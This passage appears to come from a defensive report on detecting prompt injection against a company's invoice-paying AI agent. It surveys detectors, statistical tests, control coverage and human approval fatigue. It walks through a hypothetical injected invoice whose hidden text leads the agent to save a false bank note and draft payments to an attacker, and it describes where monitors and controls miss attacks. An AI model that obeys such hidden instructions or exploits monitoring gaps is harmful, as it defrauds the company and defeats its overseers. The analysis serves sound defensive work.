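None of these studies measured e-mail, which is how outsiders reach the invoice agent. The nearest evidence is *Notes from Underground*, a report on closed criminal forums by the e-mail security company Proofpoint. Sellers there offer tools, from about 150 dollars a month, that generate e-mails, PDFs and calendar invitations with injected instructions. One sample PDF looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but hid an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. The antivirus products that scanned it found nothing wrong. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or at large scale.

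The low success rate on web pages should not reassure the company much, because most of those pages contained generic instructions that were not written for a particular agent. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which an instruction hidden in an e-mail worked every time on a summariser without safeguards. Someone who sends a false invoice to a company known to use an invoice agent can likewise prepare an instruction for that agent.

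### Why actions are stronger evidence than suspicious text

Suspicious text is an unreliable sign of an attack, because much of it is harmless and attackers can avoid the obvious phrases. In Munirathinam's tests, rule-based detection caught about 92 per cent of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler ones.

Actions are harder to disguise than instructions. An attacker can write an instruction in any language or put it in a picture, but to steal money they still need a payment to an account they control, and the company can notice that account without anticipating the wording. The company can also define normal actions fairly precisely, since the agent has one job and few tools, but it can't control how suppliers write. So signals from tool use, data flow, and identity and privilege usually deserve more attention than a strange sentence.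 They also show how much harm an attack could do. Sewani told Infosecurity Magazine that "the impact scales with AI privilege", and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk.

Text is still worth monitoring because it arrives before the agent acts, and a company that waits for the payment may be too late to stop it. Text can also reveal attacks that use only normal actions. A dishonest supplier already in the supplier file, for example, could send an invoice for 900 euros against an order for 600, with a hidden line telling the agent to treat the amounts as matching. The agent would make its usual three calls and pay an approved account. To catch this, the company would have to find the hidden line or compare the two amounts itself.

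### One injected invoice as a sequence

On 3 December, an 870-euro invoice arrives from a supplier whose mailbox an attacker has taken over. The supplier file is up to date. The log of run 7310 contains the following events.

| Time | Event | Family | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The agent opens the PDF, which contains 400 characters that do not appear on the visible page | Incoming text | Scanner software added a text layer |
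| 09:14:06 | It looks up the purchase order, and the amount matches | None | Normal step |
| 09:14:09 | It searches the mailbox for "new bank details" | Tool use | The supplier had announced a change |
| 09:14:13 | It tries to add an account to the supplier file and receives a refusal | Identity and privilege | The agent's instructions are out of date |
| 09:14:16 | It saves a note that the supplier has a new account | Memory and retrieval | The supplier really has changed banks |
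| 09:14:20 | It drafts a payment to that account, and the payment tool holds it | Tool use | The same |

Each event has a plausible explanation on its own. Suppose that an agent completes 10,000 runs on a normal day, of which 2 per cent contain hidden text, 1 per cent include an extra mailbox search and 0.1 per cent end in a held draft. If these events were unrelated, all three would occur in the same run only once in 500 days on average.

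They are probably related, so that figure is too optimistic. For example, a supplier that changes banks may send a redesigned invoice with a hidden text layer, which leads the agent to search for an explanation, and the draft is then held. The company should count how often the combination occurs in its own records instead of multiplying the separate rates.

The order of events helps to separate the two explanations. If the agent had searched the mailbox after the hold, it might have been trying to find out why the account did not match. Here it searched before the hold and tried to change the supplier file before it had drafted anything. The origin of the account number is even more useful, because the number first appears in the run at 09:14:02, in text that nobody looking at the invoice could see. A supplier that had really changed banks would print the new number on the page so that the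 accounts department could read it.

At 11:40 a second invoice arrives from the same supplier, this time without hidden text. The agent reads the note it saved that morning and drafts a payment of 910 euros to the attacker's account. The payment tool holds this draft too. On its own, the second run looks like a malfunction, because the e-mail is clean but the account is wrong. If the log records which notes the model read, Lind can trace the account back to run 7310 in a few minutes.

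Sequences can also extend over many messages from one sender. Munirathinam built a tracker to record messages that fall just below the alarm threshold. In a test, after ten such messages from one source, the tracker blocked a later message from that source even though it was also below the usual threshold. An attacker who tries different wordings until one works would produce this kind of pattern, unless they changed the sender's address each time.

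A more careful attacker would skip the mailbox search and the attempt to edit the supplier file, leaving only the hidden text, the note and the held draft as signs. If the attacker had first persuaded a clerk to add the account to the supplier file, the earliest sign would be the clerk's change, which is in the accounting system's records, not the agent's log.

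## How far can the alarms be trusted?

Lind could reconstruct the attack in run 7310 because she already had a reason to open its log. On most days she has to rely on a detector to flag the runs she reads. Even a good detector will flag mostly harmless runs, because almost all of the agent's runs are harmless.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose that 2 of a day's 10,000 runs are attacks. A detector has a recall of 90 per cent, so it catches 90 per cent of attacks, and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it also flags 1 per cent of harmless runs. On an average day Lind receives 1.8 true alarms and 100 false ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and here it is less than 2 per cent. The general formula is:

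precision = (a × recall) ÷ (a × recall + (1 − a) × false-alarm rate)

Here *a* is the share of runs that are attacks. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 91 per cent. Judging a detector only by its recall and false-alarm rate, without considering how rare attacks are, is called the base-rate fallacy.

Lind could open a run only if a second signal with the same rates also fires. If the two signals are independent, together they catch 81 per cent of attacks, or 1.6 a day, and flag one harmless run a day. Precision rises to about 62 per cent, but the company misses about 0.4 attacks a day instead of 0.2.

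Real signals often fire together for innocent reasons, such as a supplier's change of bank. If 30 per cent of the harmless runs that trip the first signal also trip the second, Lind gets 30 false alarms a day instead of one. If all of them do, Lind still gets all 100. Overlap on attacks is helpful, though. If the second signal fires on every attack the first one catches, the pair still catches 1.8 a day. The company should therefore look for two signals that respond to the same attacks but to different innocent events.

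Two language models reading the same log may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer to benchmark questions, and that the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The questions were not about attacks, but the results are a reason to measure how often two model-based detectors fail together before relying on their agreement.

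Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses a two-stage classifier to check many of its actions before they happen. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full system wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent and the full system missed 17 per cent. The invoice agent makes about 30,000 tool calls a day, so even a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 120 false alarms a day.

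An outside test of the same product gave much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, across 253 actions, the system missed 81 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 19.8 per cent of the harmless ones. The test used tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old code branches, with some instructions more specific than others. Some actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70 per cent of the dangerous ones that did. The two sets of figures need not contradict each other, since recall and false-alarm rates depend on the cases in the test.

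### Why good test scores can mislead

Tests of detectors usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real work does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. None varied that share.

They then tested several detectors themselves. One counted which tools an agent called and combined the counts with features such as the length of the run. Its AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks attacks above harmless runs, was 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. At the threshold they chose from the training data, the detector caught 77 per cent of attacks but also flagged 19 per cent of harmless runs. If 2 per cent of runs were attacks, it would give about 12 false alarms for every true one. At the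 invoice agent's rate of 0.02 per cent, it would give 1.5 true alarms and about 1,900 false ones a day.

The false-alarm rate also depended on the mix of harmless runs. The same detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 per cent of those that resembled attacks. A company whose suppliers often change banks would get more false alarms than one with the same suppliers every month.

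Some high scores came from peculiarities of the test data. A detector that read the full text of each run had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, because the program that generated them used different wording for harmless runs and attacks. The same detector scored 0.520, barely better than chance, on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's goal, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either collection. Even so, with an openly available model and a 2 per cent attack rate, only about one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

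New tools can also make a detector unreliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the false-alarm rate of a detector that read the sequence of calls rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. Training the detector with some of the tool names hidden kept that rate below 10 per cent.

Even tests that do allow for rarity usually assume many more attacks than the invoice company faces. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as judge caught 95.4 per cent of rogue runs with a false-alarm rate of 5.6 per cent. Because 8.1 per cent of the runs were rogue, about 60 per cent of its alarms were true. At the invoice company, the same judge would raise about 560 false alarms a day and two true ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a minimum standard for a useful monitor, which is to miss at most a quarter of bad cases and be right in at least 70 per cent of its alarms. If 8 per cent of cases were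 bad, a monitor that missed a quarter of them could meet this standard with a false-alarm rate of 2.8 per cent. With two attacks in 10,000 runs, the rate would have to be about 0.006 per cent, or less than one false alarm a day.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. It avoids the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because that score changes with the share of attacks in the test. The paper's false-alarm limit of 10 per cent would be far too high for the invoice company, but the method suits the company well. If Lind's team can check 20 alarms a day, the company needs to know a detector's recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent.

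The company can easily measure its false-alarm rate by running the detector silently for a month and counting the alarms, since almost all of those 300,000 runs will be harmless. To measure recall, it needs to plant attacks, because it doesn't know which real attacks the detector missed.

### Small changes that last

Some problems are too small to stand out on any one day. Held drafts average 10 a day, with a normal range of 5 to 15. If the average rises to 13 and stays there, most days will still fall within the range. A cumulative-sum test adds up these small excesses:

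S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t is above h

Here x_t is the number of standard deviations by which the day's count exceeds the normal average. If the average is 10 held drafts and the standard deviation is 3, a day with 13 has an x_t of 1. The test subtracts an allowance, k, every day, so the sum tends to fall back to zero when nothing has changed. The sum can't fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't offset a later rise. *Statistical Process Control*, a university course (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting k to half the rise one wants to detect, which is 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation. Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection.

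With k = 0.5 and h = 5, nine days after such a rise might look like this.

| Day | Held drafts | x | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.67 | 4.33 |
| 9 | 14 | 1.33 | 5.17: alarm |

Every count is within the normal range. A simpler test, which raises an alarm only when a single day's count is more than three standard deviations from the average, would have required at least 20 held drafts in one day.

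*Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, from the statistical software maker JMP, reports that the cumulative-sum test takes 10.4 observations on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, while the three-sigma test takes 43.96. The cumulative-sum test also gives fewer false alarms. When nothing has changed, it gives one every 465 observations on average, compared with one every 370 for the three-sigma test. These figures are for tests that watch for both rises and falls.

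The three-sigma test detects large jumps, above about 2.5 standard deviations, faster than the other test does, so it makes sense to run both. Sixty held drafts in one day would set off either test immediately.

These averages assume that each day's count is independent of the previous day's. The invoice company's counts probably aren't independent, because a supplier that changes banks can cause holds for several days, and invoices pile up at the end of the month. In an example from Bourazas, a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38 because neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count from the normal pattern of counts and apply the test to the prediction errors.

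The test is also slow to detect rare attacks. If two attacks a day each add one held draft, the daily average rises from 10 to 12, and an alarm takes about three weeks, after about 40 attacks. The test is much better at detecting a lasting change in the system than at catching a particular false invoice.

### Monitoring each step of a run

The cumulative-sum test can also follow the steps within a single run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict what the next step should look like. It uses a numerical summary of the step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool, the response time and any error. The monitor adds the differences between predicted and actual steps to separate running sums for text, uncertainty and actions, and raises an alarm if any sum passes its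 limit. It needs no language model to judge the steps and takes less than a millisecond per step.

Dubey tested this approach on 2,823 runs from 25 data sets. Most of the failures were faults Dubey introduced deliberately, such as broken tool results, not attacks. The results are therefore better evidence about malfunctions than about exploitation.

The main monitor was good at detecting changes in behaviour. Depending on the data set, it caught 48 to 100 per cent of runs in which the agent repeated itself. It caught 66 to 86 per cent of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five data sets that contained them. Detection of cascading tool errors ranged from 17 to 100 per cent. The monitor was weakest when the content was wrong but the agent behaved normally, and it caught at most 20 per cent of cases in which the agent retrieved the wrong document. Adding content checks raised detection of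 content faults from 27 to 58 per cent across ten data sets.

The closest evidence on security comes from ATBench, an outside collection of runs labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor caught about half of the runs in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4 per cent of those with inaccurate information. So an injected instruction might set off the monitor if it makes the invoice agent search the mailbox, but probably wouldn't if it only changes the amount on a payment.

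Simple checks did better than the statistical monitor on some tasks. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates the agent's total from the tool results it received, and another that confirms the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96 per cent of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54 per cent of failures and flagged 11 healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so he tested them again on 120 new ones. They caught 93 per cent of the failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs.

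There were no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, or 230 false alarms a day at the invoice company. Another check, which tests whether a tool result has a permitted format, gave no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, so its upper limit is about 16 a day. It caught 46 per cent of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the material the agent was reading.

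Dubey also tested a language model as a judge. On 161 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55 per cent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, whereas he had first assumed rates of 90 and 2 per cent. A stronger current model might do better. The judge detected every change of goal but only 18 per cent of the cases of corrupted material, while the statistical monitor detected all the corrupted-material cases in the same data set. Sending uncertain cases from one to the other is therefore worthwhile, even though neither is very reliable alone.

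Thirty runs without introduced faults still produced 11 failures. In seven of these, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and a five-line check for an empty final step caught all seven. The monitor caught only one of three fabricated figures, and a version calibrated for these runs' settings still flagged 36 per cent of healthy runs. The company would have to calibrate such a monitor on its own agent and recalibrate it after changing the model.

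### Rules over sequences of tool calls

Rules can state what should happen before a risky action. For the invoice agent, a rule might forbid payments above 1,000 euros unless a clerk has approved that amount to that account. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five such general rules, written in a formal logic. They require earlier approval for deletions, the removal of protections, payments, sending data outside, and changes to settings or devices. The program MonPoly checks a log against the rules.

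The team applied the rules to recorded runs without running any agents. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8 per cent of 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which a series of ordinary-looking calls ends in a harmful one. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3 per cent. At that rate, the invoice company would get more than 2,900 false alarms a day.

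Most of these false alarms came from missing information in the logs. AgentDojo doesn't let the user approve actions, so a rule that requires approval flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97 per cent of successful attacks and 79 per cent of harmless runs.

A more specific rule worked better. It flagged a payment only if the account being paid had not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, it had a false-alarm rate of 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the general payment rule, but detection fell from 79 to 70 per cent. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 25 harmless banking runs. However, in 700 harmless runs from many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which accepts an account only if it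 came from a lookup the agent had made. This version caught the same attacks with no extra false alarms.

The invoice company already has a similar rule in its payment tool, which holds only about 10 of 10,000 drafts a day, or 0.1 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the test. The difference is plausible because the supplier file lists nearly every account the company normally pays, whereas a bank customer's recent transactions leave out many legitimate recipients.

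In AgentDojo, at least one general rule fired before the final harmful call in 52 per cent of successful attacks, and only at that call in another 18 per cent. Legitimate but risky actions may have set off some of the early alarms. In STAC, a rule fired before the harmful step in only 12 per cent of attacks, because the earlier steps usually looked harmless. In another 61 per cent, a rule fired only at the harmful step. The rules missed actions outside their five categories, such as calendar changes, and couldn't detect harmful wording in e-mails. Kekatos and colleagues describe the general rules as a "triage filter" rather than a means of blocking actions.

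### Rules that choose what a model should audit

A language model can judge an unusual action in context, but asking it about every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) therefore first uses rules that are cheap to run to pick out risky actions, such as a transfer of data after the agent has read something sensitive. Before each of these actions happens, an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the preceding steps and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run.

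Sonnet 5.5 also adjusted the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. The team then tested the system on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. The unsafe runs include malicious requests by users and careless mistakes by agents, as well as prompt injection.

Auditing every action caught 81.5 per cent of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8 per cent of safe ones. When rules screened the actions first, the system caught 72.8 per cent of unsafe runs and flagged 5.9 per cent of safe ones, while using 69 per cent less text. With the original rules and instructions, before they were adjusted, it caught only 37 per cent of unsafe runs.

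Ten unsafe runs showed up only in the full audit. In five of them, the rules had skipped the important action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded as element numbers without the button's text. In the other five runs, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

The recall figure also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude's provider sometimes refused to process a log because it contained harmful material, and Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each refusal as an alarm. Refusals accounted for 14 of the system's 59 detections, and without them recall could be as low as 55.6 per cent. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in practice, but Lind gets no explanation with these alarms.

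The false-alarm rate of 5.9 per cent comes from four false alarms in 68 safe runs, so the true rate could easily be 2 or 14 per cent. On another set of runs, used for validation, it was 24 per cent. Even at 5.9 per cent, the invoice company would get 590 false alarms a day. In two simulated systems, the detector caught all 20 attacks and flagged none of 20 harmless runs, but the harmless runs contained few sensitive actions that could have triggered false alarms.

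### What each detector would miss

The studies used different cases, so the percentages below do not rank the detectors.

| Detector | Caught | Harmless runs flagged | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor (Dubey) | 54% of faults | 11 of 63 | Plausible wrong values; slow changes of goal |
| Recalculation and required calls (Dubey) | 96% of faults | 0 of 63 | Anything without a specific check |
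| Five general rules (Kekatos and colleagues) | 70% of AgentDojo attacks | 36 of 123 | Unlisted actions; harmful wording |
| Rules and model auditor (Zhang, Yang and Xu) | 73% of unsafe runs | 4 of 68 | Actions the rules skip; cases the model judges too mildly |

The statistical monitor and the account rule would probably miss a dishonest supplier who bills 900 euros for a 600-euro order, because the agent pays a known account in its usual three calls. A model auditor might notice the supplier's hidden line if the rules sent every payment to it. But Zhang, Yang and Xu's system shortens ordinary tool results, and a similar system could cut that line out. A program that compares the invoice with the purchase order would catch the difference every time.

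In run 7310, by contrast, the account rule is enough to stop the payment. All four detectors could miss a payment to a false account that a clerk has already added to the supplier file.

For an agent with such a narrow job, the company should start with exact checks on accounts, amounts and required steps. It can reserve a model auditor for the few runs that pass those checks but look unusual. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its recall, as Munirathinam also found, so the company should treat recall on a fixed set of attacks as an optimistic estimate.

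### Matching the response to the alarm

Lind can't respond personally to every alarm in time, so the first responses have to be automatic. In run 7310, the draft payment came only 18 seconds after the hidden text. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as timely if it comes between the agent's first harmful decision and the completion of the attack. In their prompt-injection cases, that interval was typically two messages long.

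The less work and disruption a response causes, the less certain operators need to be that the alarm is true. As a rough rule, a response is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is true, multiplied by the loss the response would prevent, is greater than the loss from that work and disruption.

Recording a run takes almost no resources, so even a weak signal such as hidden text justifies it. The harness can mark the run, keep its full text beyond the usual deletion date and add it to the daily counts. If several marked runs share a sender, Lind can examine them together.

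Restricting permissions needs somewhat more confidence, but not much if harmless runs rarely use those permissions. After finding hidden text, the harness could stop the agent from saving notes or searching the mailbox for the rest of that run. About 200 runs a day contain hidden text, and most of them need neither permission. In run 7310, this would have prevented the false note that affected the second invoice. Blocking payment drafts would be much more disruptive, since the agent could no longer do its job.

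Requiring approval makes sense even when very few alarms are true. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to check a payment, at a cost of 2 euros, and catches half of the false payments, which average 900 euros. If no other control would have stopped the payment, a check is worthwhile when at least 0.44 per cent of alarms are true. The detector from the first example is well above this threshold, at nearly 2 per cent, although checking its 100 alarms a day would take a clerk about five hours. The judge in *StepShield* would fall below it, at about 0.36 per cent, with two true alarms and 560 false ones.

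This works only if the clerk looks at the original invoice. Anthropic compared its classifier with people approving a programming agent's actions, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier did at least as well as manual review on every measure. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* repeats the company's warning that people should still carefully check actions on systems where a mistake would do serious damage. The people in the comparison were users clicking through prompts, and a clerk with 100 alarms a day might end up working the same way.

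A company can also require approval after several weaker alarms. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Zhang, Yang and Xu's rule of three suspicious labels added eight detections and one false alarm in their main test, but two detections and five false alarms in the validation runs. The invoice company would have to use its own records to choose how many alarms should trigger approval. If a model auditor refuses or fails to respond, the payment should also go to a clerk.

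If an alarm points to a fault, the harness can go back to an earlier step and try again. Dubey found that this recovered 45 per cent of failed runs when the agent knew which check it had failed, compared with 16 per cent when it didn't. Retrying would be a poor response to a suspected injection, because the agent would still see the e-mail that contained it.

Pausing the whole agent requires the most confidence that an attack is under way. If a pause costs 5,000 euros in manual work and late payments, and would prevent 9,000 euros of false payments, the probability of an attack has to be above 56 per cent. Two independent signals, with a precision of 62 per cent, would be just enough. A single event with almost no innocent explanation, such as a call to a decoy tool, would also be enough. Often the company can pause payments to one supplier instead, which costs much less and so requires less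 confidence. If a payment call matches no run in a complete log, someone may be using the agent's key directly. The company should then revoke the key as well, because pausing the harness would not stop that person.

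## Which signals show that a control has weakened?

On a normal day, the filter for hidden text flags about 200 of the invoice agent's 10,000 runs. Suppose that one Monday it flags none. It is more likely that something has broken than that all the suppliers stopped sending scanned invoices with invisible text layers over the weekend. An update to the mailbox tool may now strip the formatting before the filter reads the e-mail, or the filter may have crashed and the harness kept running without it. Either fault would let attackers hide instructions freely, and Lind would have fewer alarms to check.

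The more often a control normally fires on harmless activity, the more likely it is that silence means it has failed. The payment tool holds about 10 drafts a day, nearly all of them harmless. If holds occur independently, the probability of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000, so an empty hold queue should be treated as an alarm. A decoy tool is almost never triggered innocently, so it could stay silent for a year whether or not it works. False alarms waste Lind's time, but they also show that a control is running, so the company has to do more deliberate testing of controls that produce few of them.

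The company should also record how many items each control examined, next to how many it flagged. Zero flags may be good news if an e-mail filter examined 10,000 e-mails, but if it examined none, the filter is off.

### Coverage and effectiveness

A control loses coverage when actions stop passing through it. It loses effectiveness when they still pass through it but it misses more of the bad ones. Both matter for the final result:

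share of attacks stopped = coverage × recall on what the control examines

A filter that examines every e-mail with a recall of 95 per cent stops 95 per cent of attacks. If it examines only 80 per cent of e-mails, and attacks are spread evenly across all e-mails, it stops 76 per cent of attacks, even though its recall on the e-mails it examines is unchanged. An attacker who discovers the gap will send every attack through it, and the share stopped can then fall close to zero.

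Claude Code shows how a control's coverage can shrink. Users can write standing rules that allow certain commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these rules normally apply before the classifier that checks risky actions. A user who has allowed every Python command would have exempted all of them from the check. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules for this reason, but Anthropic admits that its list of them can't be complete. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of those rules allowed practically anything.

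The classifier's own mistakes are a problem of effectiveness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. Such misses could become more common if users gave vaguer instructions, even while every action still passed through the classifier.

### Measuring coverage with guardscope

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, the source of the earlier comparison of recording positions, to measure coverage. Its first stage analyses a control's source code and predicts which of the 15 routes the control can check. The second stage runs the 15 scripted actions and uses the operating-system sensor to sort them into three groups. A "checked" action passed through the control, a "bypassed" one took effect without a check, and a "prevented" one was stopped by a barrier outside the control's policy, such as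 a network block.

Toyoda and colleagues tried eight arrangements with an agent harness called Pi, ranging from no control to a control in the operating system. They repeated one arrangement with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got the same counts. The controls included Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, the open-source gateway agentgateway, Pi's own permission system and ActPlane.

| Arrangement | Checked | Bypassed | Share unchecked |
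|---|---|---|---|
| Pi's permissions plus Microsoft's gateway | 7 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| ActPlane, in the operating system | 7 of 15 (6 allowed, 1 denied) | 8 of 15 | 53% |

The two arrangements missed different actions, so running both should leave only one action unchecked, a type of network message that ActPlane had no hook for. Adding a network block to a gateway also prevented the script's two direct network connections.

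The script behind the 53 per cent deliberately mixes different kinds of action, whereas the invoice agent makes almost nothing but tool calls, so the figure is not an estimate for a real agent. An action counts as "checked" if it passed through the control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. A routine system update could therefore switch off a control of this kind while the agent kept working normally, so it makes sense to repeat the scripted actions after each update.

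The company can also use the bank statement to measure coverage each day, by dividing the number of payments with a recorded account check by the number of payments on the statement. If the bank executed 9,800 payments and the payment tool checked 9,310, coverage is 95 per cent. The remaining 490 reached the bank by another route, perhaps a batch-payment function that a developer added to save fees.

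### Indicators for five controls

| Control | Coverage | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | E-mails scanned ÷ e-mails the agent read | Planted attacks caught ÷ attacks planted |
| Permissions | Calls with a fresh permission check ÷ all calls | Permissions used in 90 days ÷ permissions granted; permissions now − permissions at the last approval |
| Human approval | Payments above 1,000 euros with a recorded approval ÷ all payments above 1,000 euros | Approvals ÷ decisions; median time per decision; approvals later reversed ÷ approvals |
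| Logging and redaction | Steps with a given field filled in ÷ steps taken | Planted secrets masked ÷ secrets planted |
| Configuration | Settings compared ÷ settings that affect behaviour | Settings that differ from the approved version ÷ settings compared |

Suppose the company approved six permissions for the agent at launch and the agent used all of them. It now has 14 and has used seven in the past 90 days, so the used share has fallen from 100 to 50 per cent. An unused permission doesn't benefit the company but could help an attacker. Some will have a rare legitimate use, such as closing the accounts in January, so the owner should ask before removing them. The count also doesn't reflect how dangerous each permission is. For example, being able to edit the supplier file is riskier than having ten read-only permissions.

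The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to log changes in privileges and audit them regularly for drift. That audit should include standing approvals, such as "always allow" options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that these options reduce interruptions but silently widen what an agent can do without a check.

The company should calculate log coverage separately for each field. If each step has nine fields and only the approval field is always empty, average completeness is still 89 per cent, but nobody can find out who approved a payment. Gaps like this are common, at least in research data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of recorded agent runs that rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. The company can't count the secrets that its masking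 program failed to recognise, so it needs to test redaction with planted data. For example, it can put made-up account numbers in test invoices and search the logs for them.

The company checks the configuration every day by comparing stored hashes of the approved system prompt, tool definitions, filter rules and alarm thresholds with hashes of the live versions. A difference that matches no approved change is either a mistake or an attack. The comparison won't detect changes the provider makes to the model without changing its name. The supplier file is supposed to change, so a hash that stays the same for six weeks is a warning sign, and the company should monitor the file's age.

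An unchanged instruction may also do less than it appears to. In the instruction files covered by another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so they depended on the model following the text. The text can also disappear when the harness summarises a long run, even though a hash of the file would still match. In one set of tests, such summaries kept only 17 per cent of users' constraints on average. This loss is unlikely for the invoice agent because its runs are short, but the company should still list its written rules and count how many a program enforces.

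### Human approval

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts; it had earlier reported 93 per cent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they are willing to say no, but people also reject plans because they prefer another approach.

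An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But the share who refused also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which the low stakes don't explain. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

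A similar drift appears over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between each person's first and last tenth of reviews. The size of the code changes stayed about the same, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. The agents may have improved during those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The study did not measure code quality directly.

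The time from submission to review can be a misleading measure of care because it includes time spent waiting in a queue. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but they think requests were probably waiting longer while reviewers spent less time on each. The invoice company should therefore start timing when the clerk opens the original invoice. If clerks approve payments without opening it, that alone shows the control has weakened.

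*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, and only 20 per cent logged or audited agents' actions. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 per cent still approved some actions without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70 against 43 per cent). But developers who inspected the exact changes in the code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

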